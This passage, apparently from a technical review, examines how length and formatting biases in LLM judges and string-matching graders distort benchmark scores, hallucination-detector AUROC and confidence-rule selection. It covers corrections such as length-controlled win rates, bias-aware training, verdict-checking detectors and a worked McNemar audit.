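The clinicians' preferences were therefore a good guide to accuracy, but only when they saw a difference in accuracy. The same clinicians gave these ratings, though, and their choices may have influenced the ratings. A clinician who missed an error in a long answer would have both preferred it and rated it too highly.

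Clinicians also gave a failing accuracy score to 49.6% of the long answers in the data, compared with 24.1% of the short ones. The extra length may not have caused the errors, because hard questions may need longer answers. Failures were also more common on long questions, and some models had to interpret images of heart recordings, which nearly all of them failed to do.

Experiments with readers suggest that people can miss errors in long answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of the explanations accompanying a model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A judge trained to match such readers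 would also learn to put more trust in answers with longer explanations, whether or not the answers were right.

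## What do biased grades do to the results built on them?

Biased grades can put two systems in the wrong order, as happened with the two versions of InstructGPT. They can also distort tests of detectors, which flag a model's wrong answers without access to the correct ones, and of confidence methods, which estimate how likely an answer is to be right. To test either kind of method, researchers have a model answer a few thousand questions, label every answer right or wrong, and check how well the method's scores match the labels.

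The labels usually come from a string test or a judge. If the grader and the method both respond to length, the method can look good without finding any errors.

### How a useless detector scores 0.60

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

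Suppose a model writes 50 long answers and 50 short ones, and half of each are right. A detector treats every long answer as right and every short one as wrong. It is useless, and its true AUROC is 0.5. The judge that supplies the labels wrongly accepts 10 of the 25 long wrong answers but makes no other mistakes:

| Judge's label | Long answers | Short answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 35 | 25 | 60 |
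| Wrong | 15 | 25 | 40 |

There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair an answer labelled right with one labelled wrong. In 35 × 25 = 875 of them, the first is long and the second is short, so the detector gets the pair right. In 35 × 15 + 25 × 25 = 1,150, both have the same length and the detector ties. Therefore:

AUROC = (875 + 0.5 × 1,150) / 2,400 ≈ 0.60

The same ten errors would lower a perfect detector's score, for separating right answers from wrong ones, from 1 to 0.92. If five of the wrongly accepted answers had been long and five short, the length detector would have stayed at 0.50. If the judge had instead rejected ten long right answers, a detector that treats short answers as more likely to be right would have scored 0.60.

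Random errors do less damage. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, work out what happens when each label flips with probability p, regardless of the answer:

noisy AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With p = 0.1, a detector with a true score of 0.80 gets 0.74 and one with a true score of 0.70 gets 0.66. The gap shrinks, but the better detector still scores higher. This formula assumes that right and wrong answers are equally common. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) derive a more general one in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. It also implies that the expected ranking stays correct if the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores and the labels are better than chance. If the errors are related to the scores, the ranking can change.

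### Graders and confidence methods that share a length bias

One common confidence method multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer. Every factor is below 1, so the product shrinks as the answer grows. At 0.9 per token, an answer of five tokens gets a confidence of 0.59 and an answer of 20 tokens gets 0.12, whether or not either is right. ROUGE-L, the word-matching score described earlier, also tends to be lower for longer answers in its usual form. A study that tests this confidence method against ROUGE-L labels therefore partly measures their shared bias against longer answers.

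Santilli and colleagues tested for this effect on four models' answers to questions from four datasets. Answer length had a correlation of −0.9 with the product of the answer's token probabilities. Its correlation with the grade was −0.5 to −0.7 for the usual form of ROUGE-L and −0.7 for BERTScore, but 0.0 for a judge built on Qwen 2.5 72B. Answer length was competitive with real confidence methods at predicting errors when the labels came from word-matching and embedding methods, but it ranked last when the labels came from judges.

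They also had four people label each of 450 answers. The table shows how closely several graders agreed with those labels. AlignScore is a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent, and ROUGE-L recall is a version of ROUGE-L that doesn't penalize extra words.

| Grader | Cohen's kappa with each of the four people |
|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.82–0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as a judge | 0.80–0.85 |
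| ROUGE-L recall | 0.71–0.75 |
| ROUGE-L, pass mark 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.13–0.16 |
| People with each other | 0.83–0.86 |

The two language-model graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. ROUGE-L's problems come partly from its pass mark. Lowering the pass mark from 0.3 to 0.1 raised kappa to between 0.45 and 0.47, but the best pass mark differed between datasets.

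A detector trained on biased labels can also learn their bias. Santilli and colleagues trained two small classifiers on a model's internal states to predict whether its answers were right. Scores from the classifier trained on ROUGE-L labels had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length, compared with 0.0 for the one trained on judge labels.

These results support using models as judges, but the models being graded had been told to answer in a single brief sentence, and the answers plotted in the paper are at most about 250 characters long. The test therefore could not have revealed problems with longer answers, such as the GPT-3.5 judge's difficulty with Bing Chat's.

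### When length rivals a sophisticated detector

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of factual questions, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from GPT-4o mini. Many detectors did much worse with GPT-4o mini's labels. Perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, fell the most. Its AUROC on Mistral's answers to one dataset went from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, calculated relative to the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original score.

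Even with the judge's labels, wrong answers tended to be longer, and flagging long answers worked nearly as well as some elaborate methods. This second finding is harder to interpret. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets when the prompt included five sample answers. Semantic entropy groups several answers to the same question by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary. Eigenscore compares the model's internal states across several answers.

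| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

#### Is it the answers or the labels?

The models may really write more when they are wrong. The paper suggests that a model adds context to keep a false answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. The paper also counts refusals as wrong, and a sentence saying the model doesn't know is usually longer than a name. Either explanation would make length a useful sign that an answer is wrong.

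Alternatively, GPT-4o mini may have rejected too many long right answers. When people checked 200 answers, about 26% of those it had called wrong were apparently right. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which GPT-4o mini and ROUGE-L disagreed, so the usual rate is probably lower. They don't report whether the wrongly rejected answers were long.

As a rough calculation, suppose half of the answers are right and length has no connection with correctness. For length to reach an AUROC of 0.69 through false rejections alone, the judge would have to reject nearly a quarter of the right answers, and they would have to be exactly the longest ones. GPT-3.5 rejected an even larger share of Bing Chat's right answers, but its rejections didn't follow length that closely. So at least some of the signal probably comes from the answers, though the labels may exaggerate it.

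In the paper, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 on one dataset, with no new content. This is good evidence against ROUGE-L labels, but it doesn't test the judge's labels. Calculating the AUROC of length with human labels would be a direct test.

When Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged results over several graders, answer length was among the three best of 14 methods in 31% of their tests, compared with 12.5% for perplexity. When they used whichever grader favoured length most, its share rose to 56%. The choice of grader clearly matters, but length also did well in the averaged results. Santilli and colleagues found length much less useful, perhaps because their single-sentence answers varied less in length. The models in *The Illusion of Progress*, by contrast, often ignored instructions to be brief.

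*The Illusion of Progress* also reports a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 between Eigenscore and answer length, and concludes that detectors like Eigenscore may mainly measure length. That is possible, but if wrong answers really are longer, any good detector will correlate somewhat with length. Researchers would need to compare answers of equal length to see what the detector adds beyond length.

### True additions marked as hallucinations

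A grader's instructions can also lead it to penalise long answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two criteria that studies use for "hallucination". Reference faithfulness counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Factual correctness counts it as hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific, checkable detail is false.

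The criteria differ when an answer adds something true. If the reference is "Michio Sugeno" and the answer adds that the award is named after Frank Rosenblatt, the answer counts as hallucinated under the first criterion but not under the second. Short references support almost nothing beyond the correct answer, so longer answers have more chances to fail the first criterion.

The researchers collected 900 answers to 300 questions from three small models, and a person labelled all of them for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of the answers, and the agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.81. People found 499 answers free of hallucinations and 401 hallucinated. Seven judges then graded the answers, with a prompt for each criterion. The table shows results for three of the judges, summed across the three models.

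| Judge | Sound answers flagged, faithfulness prompt | Sound answers flagged, correctness prompt | Hallucinations missed, faithfulness prompt | Hallucinations missed, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 51% | 12% | 4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |

GPT-5.4 did the worst with the faithfulness prompt, though it arguably followed the prompt most closely. The instructions were to flag any unsupported claim and not to use outside knowledge. This is a different task from judging factual correctness, so the labels were wrong for a study of correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the same instructions more leniently.

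Two other results link these errors to answer length. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the additions from a set of answers, the share of sound answers flagged with the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Even with the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human labels on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, compared with 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens. Some of that difference may come from human error, since long answers contain more claims to check.

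The study did not test any detectors, but labels from a faithfulness prompt would probably raise the score of a detector that flags long answers, whereas verbosity bias would lower it.

### Labels from a judge that resembles the detector

Length is only one feature that a grader and a detector can share. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark in which models answer questions about a supplied text and humans carefully label the answers. The researchers also had a language model label the same answers, with 74.9% accuracy, and made a third set of labels by randomly flipping 15% of the human ones.

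They scored the detectors with F1, which here combines the share of flagged answers that are really hallucinated with the share of hallucinated answers that get flagged:

| Detector | Human labels | Model's labels | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with a few examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
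| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

The four detectors scored nearly the same with human labels, but two of them seemed far better than the others with the model's labels. Those two are variants of a judge prompted to find hallucinations. The labels also came from such a judge, so the detectors and that judge probably made many of the same mistakes. SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether several answers to one question agree, gained much less. The model's labels were wrong about a quarter of the time but still raised every detector's score, whereas randomly flipped labels lowered every score.

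Santilli and colleagues recommend language models as graders, but warn that using the same model in both the grader and the confidence method could inflate the results.

Noisy labels did less harm in training than in testing. When Chen and colleagues trained the Mistral detector on labels with various kinds of error and tested it on human labels, its F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643.

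### Which errors reverse a choice between two confidence rules?

A model's answers may be right only 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. Developers therefore compare the raw confidence with adjusted versions, fitted on labelled answers, and keep the one with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong). *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows how grading errors can lead developers to make the wrong choice.

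For one correct answer in the data, the raw confidence was 1.00 and an adjusted rule gave 0.72. The correct label is 1, so the squared-error penalty is 0 for the raw confidence and 0.28² ≈ 0.08 for the adjusted rule. Exact match labelled the answer 0 because its wording differed from the reference. That changed the penalties to 1.00 and 0.52, which made the adjusted rule look better.

The effect of all such errors on the comparison between rules a and b is:

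Δₛ − Δ_Y = −2 Σ wᵢ (pₐᵢ − p_bᵢ)(sᵢ − Yᵢ)

Grading errors can make the difference between two confidence rules' weighted Brier scores larger or smaller than it would be with human labels. An error has no effect if both rules give the answer the same confidence. Otherwise, a false rejection helps the less confident rule, and a false acceptance helps the more confident one. Errors that help each rule equally cancel out, but many errors in one direction add up if the same rule is less confident on all of those answers.

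In the main test, exact match rejected 48 of 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The chosen rules looked better than raw confidence by 0.239 points when scored with exact match's labels, but were worse by 0.103 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) when scored with human labels on the same answers. If a system gave only answers with at least 0.8 confidence, the chosen rules would withhold 57.4 more right answers per 100 and only 7.8 more wrong ones. The harm was smaller on a new set of questions, where the chosen rule was worse by 0.017 and the interval included zero.

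Exact match caused this reversal, but judges can make the same kind of error. Feng and colleagues found 26 correct answers that disagreed with an incomplete or outdated reference. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges also given relevant facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. On the first set of questions, all the judges still chose the same rule as people overall, but on the new set, three judges given only the references chose a worse one.

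#### Why averaging does not remove a shared error

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose calculating a method's AUROC separately with several judges and prompts and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the random variation in their estimates. Averaging also dilutes a bias that only one judge has. In the example with 100 answers, if one judge wrongly accepts the ten long answers and three judges make no mistakes, the useless detector's average AUROC is (0.604 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 ≈ 0.53.

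But if all four judges accept the same ten answers, the average is still 0.60. Feng and colleagues point out that averaging reduces random error but leaves a shared bias in place. Judges can share a bias when, for example, they all see the same incomplete reference.

Giving a grader additional facts can reduce this kind of error. Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm that accepts answers matching the reference and checks the others against Wikipedia passages. It retrieves the passages using only the question, so a convincing wrong answer can't affect which passages it finds. On new answers, its average error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders. The improvement came from rejecting fewer right answers, but FactForm accepted more wrong answers than the strictest judge. In the one test on data not used to develop it, it did slightly worse than the best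 confidence rule.

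## What reduces these biases, and at what cost?

A reference answer helps most when a question has only one right answer. More detailed instructions helped GPT-4o on two of three datasets. Averaging across several judges doesn't remove a bias they share. Researchers have also tried correcting the scores afterwards, retraining the judge, having a second model check its verdicts, and changing its prompt. In almost all of their tests, the judge compares two answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges that mark single answers correct or incorrect.

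### Correcting the win rate for length

AlpacaEval reports how often GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, prefers a model's answers to those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what this win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the probability of a win:

P(win) = logistic( θₘ − θ_b + φₘ · tanh(Δ / σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

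The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The θ terms are the general strengths of the tested model m and the baseline b. Δ is how much longer the tested model's answer is, σ is the standard deviation of these differences, and φₘ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so an extra 1,000 words counts for less than twice as much as an extra 500. γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and the ψ terms let that difficulty affect the two models differently.

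After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. Suppose θₘ − θ_b is −0.4, φₘ is 0.8, the answer is one standard deviation longer and the instruction term is zero. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61, so the predicted probability of a win is logistic(0.21) ≈ 55%. Setting the length term to zero lowers it to logistic(−0.4) ≈ 40%.

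To test the correction, they asked models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. The table shows win rates for three of the six models:

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Ordinary | Ordinary, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
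| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

After the correction, asking for detailed instead of ordinary answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by only 1.6 points, compared with 14.3 before, and no longer helped Mixtral. Claude 2.1 still gained 5.0 points, compared with 8.7 before. Asking for concise answers still lowered GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 8.1 points and Claude 2.1's by 7.1.

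It also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this increase falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Some models changed rank substantially. A GPT-4 model from June 2023 rose 20 places, as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A version of Mistral whose answers were more than twice as long fell eight places, as its win rate went from 34.9% to 30.0%.

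#### What the correction can remove

The regression estimates φₘ from how a model's results vary with the length of its answers. If the model writes more on instructions that need more, and wins there because it covers more, the regression attributes some of that success to length. The corrected win rate is then lower than the model deserves. This could happen, since people in the experiments by Hu and colleagues preferred GPT-4's longer answers even more strongly than the judge did. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes users want to compare models as if their answers were equally long.

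A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to their shortness. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of φₘ, which reduced the corrected figure to 12.2%. An alternative that calculates separate win rates for longer and shorter answers and then averages them was far easier to exploit, with a gain of 40.8 points.

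Unlike a fixed penalty on long answers, the method could in principle also correct for a judge that penalises length, as several 2026 judges do, because φₘ can be negative. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding other features, such as the presence of lists, to the regression in the same way. But the correction applies only to a model's overall win rate. It can't identify which wrong answers the judge accepted, so it is little help to someone who needs individual verdicts.

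### Training on polished wrong answers

Park and colleagues tried to reduce the judge's biases by training it on plain good answers paired with polished wrong ones. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that showed a particular bias, but these were rarely difficult enough. Asking for particular kinds of error worked better.

For 3,062 pairs, they got the bad answer by having GPT-4 answer a slightly different question, as in the example about saving water instead of energy, and took the good answer from a weaker model or an existing dataset. For the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a bad answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact or a missing part. The sample answer in their instructions is a fluent description of the kookaburra with the false claim that it is native to Korea. They then discarded every pair that two existing judges both got right. Together with an earlier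 quality check, this removed about 60% of the pairs.

The table shows the judge's accuracy with and without training on the OffsetBias pairs. Both versions were also trained on existing preference data. In the familiar-knowledge pairs, the wrong answer repeats something widely known instead of following the instruction.

| Bias tested | Judge without the pairs | Judge with the pairs | Reward model without the pairs | Reward model with the pairs |
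|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 76.5% | 85.3% | 41.2% | 82.4% |
| Concreteness | 92.9% | 100% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Familiar knowledge | 75.0% | 83.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |

The test sets are the same small ones as before, so the judge's improvements could be chance. It went from 26 to 29 correct verdicts out of 34 on length, and from 26 to 28 out of 28 on concreteness. The reward model's drop on concreteness comes from a single pair out of 14. Its score on length doubled, which is better evidence that the training helped. The drop on familiar knowledge, from 11 to 7 pairs out of 12, suggests that the training also did some harm.

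Larger tests support a general benefit. The judge agreed with people on 77.9% of 2,568 verdicts on Zheng and colleagues' questions, up from 73.7%. It also improved on LLMBar, a test where the wrong answer often looks more appealing. Much of that improvement depended on the off-topic pairs, which resemble part of the test. When Park and colleagues left those pairs out of the training data, the judge's accuracy on LLMBar fell from 81.4% to 67.2%, but its agreement with people barely changed.

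Park and colleagues warn that a dataset made of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction. They recommend using it only to supplement other preference data.

#### Training aimed at particular biases

Zhou and colleagues also used polished wrong answers, but designed each one to target a particular bias. They had GPT-4o write extra losing answers that combined a subtle error with a feature such as a citation, a confident tone or attractive formatting. GPT-4o then checked whether the original good answer was still better, and they removed the 11.9% of examples that failed this check.

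They trained two kinds of model on this data. One was an ordinary judge that writes an explanation and a verdict. It first imitated a small set of GPT-4o's explanations and then went through reinforcement learning, in which it earned a reward for each correct verdict. The other was a reward model, trained to minimise this loss:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of the good answer, the sⱼ⁻ are the scores of the ordinary and polished bad answers, and τ is a constant. The loss is small only when the good answer scores well above all the bad ones.

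The table compares this training with ordinary preference training and with training that adds the OffsetBias pairs. The JudgeBench column shows general judging ability.

| Model and training | Correct verdicts overturned by bias | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B judge, ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B judge, OffsetBias | 20.5% | 74.8% | 66.9% | 51.4% |
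| Qwen 2.5 7B judge, bias-aware | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, OffsetBias | 27.7% | 78.4% | 63.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, bias-aware | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 56.6% |

Bias-aware training roughly halved the judge's sensitivity to bias and cut the reward model's by more than two thirds. Both lost about four points on JudgeBench. The sensitivity figures combine all the biases tested, so they don't show how much the length or concreteness bias fell.

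The comparison with OffsetBias is not quite even, because the methods differ in how they train the model as well as in their data. In a separate test, a Qwen reward model was trained on each dataset with the same loss function. Bias overturned 29.6% of its correct verdicts after training on OffsetBias and 14.4% after training on the new data, so the data probably accounts for most of the difference.

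Bias-aware training may have overcorrected the models. After it, both did better on the biased pairs than on the original ones, although the biased pairs were meant to be harder. In the tests of length, detail and formatting, the worse answer always has the feature being tested, so a judge that had learned to mark down long, detailed answers would do very well. The benchmark can't rule this out because, unlike the rerun by Lukassen and colleagues, it never adds length or detail to the better answer.

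Adding more of this data also lowered the judge's agreement with human-approved labels on another general test. Agreement fell from 61.6% to 53.2% when there were as many bias-focused pairs as ordinary ones. With one bias-focused pair for every four ordinary ones, it fell by only 0.9 points, and most of the benefit remained.

### A second model that checks the verdict

Users of a closed model can't retrain it. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), leave the judge unchanged and train a separate model, a bias detector, to check its verdicts. The detector reads the question, the candidate answers and the verdict, writes an analysis, and then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the verdict is biased. If it answers "yes", the judge reads the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector answers "no" or the process reaches a set limit.

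Their verbosity test uses 500 school maths problems. The right answer is only the final number, about two tokens long, while the wrong one contains 139 tokens of working on average. The table shows accuracy on these pairs and on LLMBar, for detectors with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters:

| Judge | Maths, alone | Maths, 8B detector | LLMBar, alone | LLMBar, 8B detector | LLMBar, 14B detector |
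|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.6% | 91.2% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22.6% | 87.0% | 42.7% | 47.2% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2% | 92.0% | 53.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 94.0% | 71.9% | 68.5% | 79.5% |
| Average of eight judges | 54.4% | 91.6% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 79.2% |

The improvement on the maths pairs is very large, but those pairs resemble the detector's training data. On LLMBar, the smaller detector raised average accuracy by only one point and made Llama 3.1 70B worse. It also reduced Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy on JudgeBench from 80.7% to 74.1%. The larger detector helped every judge on both tests. It also raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on a set of factual questions from 71.2% to 88.2%, although its verbosity training had used only maths.

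In the maths pairs, the shorter answer is always right, so a bias detector could succeed by flagging every verdict that favours the longer answer. Yang and colleagues tested for this shortcut with new pairs in which the longer answer was right. A detector trained only on "yes" and "no" labels got all of them wrong, but one trained to write out its reasons remained accurate.

Including the detector's analysis also improves the judge's accuracy. With the detector's label alone, GPT-4o's accuracy on the maths pairs rose only to 76.4%. But the analysis compares the two answers, so some of the gain may come from a second model checking the maths, which would help even an unbiased judge. The 8B detector adds about 1.5 seconds and a quarter of a cent per comparison.

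### Changing the prompt

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Soumik compared nine strategies, including the basic prompt, and reports detailed results for five. One has the judge score five criteria before giving its verdict, and another requires a step-by-step analysis. A third runs the basic prompt twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and records a tie if the verdicts disagree. The combined strategy puts the criteria and the analysis in one prompt and runs it with the answers in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

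The table shows agreement with people on 400 pairs from the data of Zheng and colleagues, together with the expansion scores, which are positive when a judge favours longer answers:

| Judge | Agreement, basic prompt | Agreement, combined | Expansion score, basic prompt | Expansion score, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
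| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

The combined strategy improved agreement for three judges, but all three also favoured longer answers more, as did GPT-4o. Because of the 16 failed expansions, part of this shift may reflect better recognition of the fuller answer. Even so, a prompt can make a judge agree more with people without reducing its preference for length. Soumik found no strategy that reduced verbosity bias across all the judges. The step-by-step prompt reduced formatting bias, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

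#### Which gains survive correction

Testing four strategies on five judges gives 20 comparisons with the basic prompt. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would appear significant by chance even if no strategy had any effect. The Holm–Bonferroni correction guards against this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

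Five gains had p-values below 0.05. The combined strategy's gains for Claude Sonnet 4 (11.5 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (7.5 points) clearly remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/18 ≈ 0.0028. The step-by-step prompt's 7.3-point gain for Claude Sonnet 4 is borderline because its p-value is below that threshold in the paper's regression (0.0009) but above it in a simpler paired test (0.004). This is why the paper reports three significant gains after correction in one place and two in another. Smaller effects may exist, since the study could reliably detect only differences of about four to five points or more.

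The benefits also depended on the questions. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, swapping the order lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 83.5% to 76.0%, GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 62.3% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 66.5% to 60.0%. One answer in each LLMBar pair is clearly better, so every tie created by a disagreement between the two orders counts as an error. In the human preference data, about a quarter of the pairs are ties, so some of the extra ties are correct. The step-by-step prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0%.

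#### Telling the judge to ignore length

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or truncating answers to a fixed length before judging. Truncation could remove the sentence that contains the right answer or the error.

Instructions to avoid these biases have worked poorly in tests. When Yang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to avoid specific biases, its accuracy on the maths pairs rose only from 56.2% to 57.6%. Lukassen and colleagues told all their judges to ignore length, but the newer ones still penalised padding, so telling those judges to penalise length could make them worse.

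*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction on a judge that marked answers to questions about recordings as correct or incorrect. The researchers compared its verdicts with their own hand grading of 93 answers. Telling the judge not to reward verbose answers lowered agreement from 92% to 89%. According to the paper, the judge began to treat length as evidence of correctness instead of checking the fact. Mentioning length may have drawn the judge's attention to it, but the drop amounts to about three answers and could be due to chance.

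Step-by-step reasoning didn't help in this study either. It took more than ten times as long, and almost a fifth of the replies contained no usable verdict. It helped Soumik's judges on a different task, which is another reason to test a prompt on the kind of answers it will grade.

### An audit with 200 wrong answers

Anyone with a set of marked answers can measure the effect on their own judge, using 200 answers that people have confirmed to be wrong, each to a different question. The judge grades the original answers, then grades versions that have been padded or put in a table without changing their claims. For the award question, "Alan Whitcombe" could become two sentences that repeat the wrong name, or a table with the year, the award and the name. Both rounds use the same prompt and reference answers.

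Suppose the results are as follows:

| | New version rejected | New version accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain version rejected** | 166 | 22 | 188 |
| **Plain version accepted** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Total** | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The judge accepted 12 of the 200 plain answers and 30 of the new versions, so false acceptance rose from 6% to 15%. McNemar's test checks whether this could be chance. It uses only the 26 verdicts that changed, because a change in the answer that has no effect should flip about as many verdicts in one direction as in the other:

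χ² = (|22 − 4| − 1)² / (22 + 4) = 289 / 26 ≈ 11.1

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here the p-value is about 0.0009, and the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 4 to 14 points. Random changes in a judge's verdicts don't raise the false positive rate, because they occur in both directions.

If a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, a rise in the grader's false acceptance rate from 6% to 15% adds 2.7 points to the model's benchmark score.

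The next step is to repeat the audit with 200 correct answers and count the false rejections. If 18 verdicts flip to "incorrect" and 3 flip to "correct", χ² is (15 − 1)² / 21 ≈ 9.3, so the judge is penalising the added material. A judge that penalises padding could pass the test on wrong answers and fail this one. Any details added to the correct answers must be true, because some grading rules fail an answer that contains a false statement.

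An experiment can separate the two biases by testing padding and details in different runs, with the controls for length and layout described earlier. Two kinds of change on two sets of answers make four tests, so under the Holm–Bonferroni correction the smallest p-value must be below 0.0125.

People should read the edited answers before giving them to the judge. When two experts checked a sample of Zhou and colleagues' training data, only 10 of the 14 answers meant to contain added details had them. The reference answers also need checking, since Nesterenko and colleagues found two faulty ones when they looked into their judge's disagreements with the human grades.

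A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the judge is unbiased. With 9 verdicts flipping one way and 4 the other, false acceptance rises by 2.5 points, but χ² is only about 1.2. Detecting an effect of that size would require a larger set. Saving the answers and rerunning the audit from time to time can also help catch changes in the judge, because the same model name can refer to different versions a few months apart.
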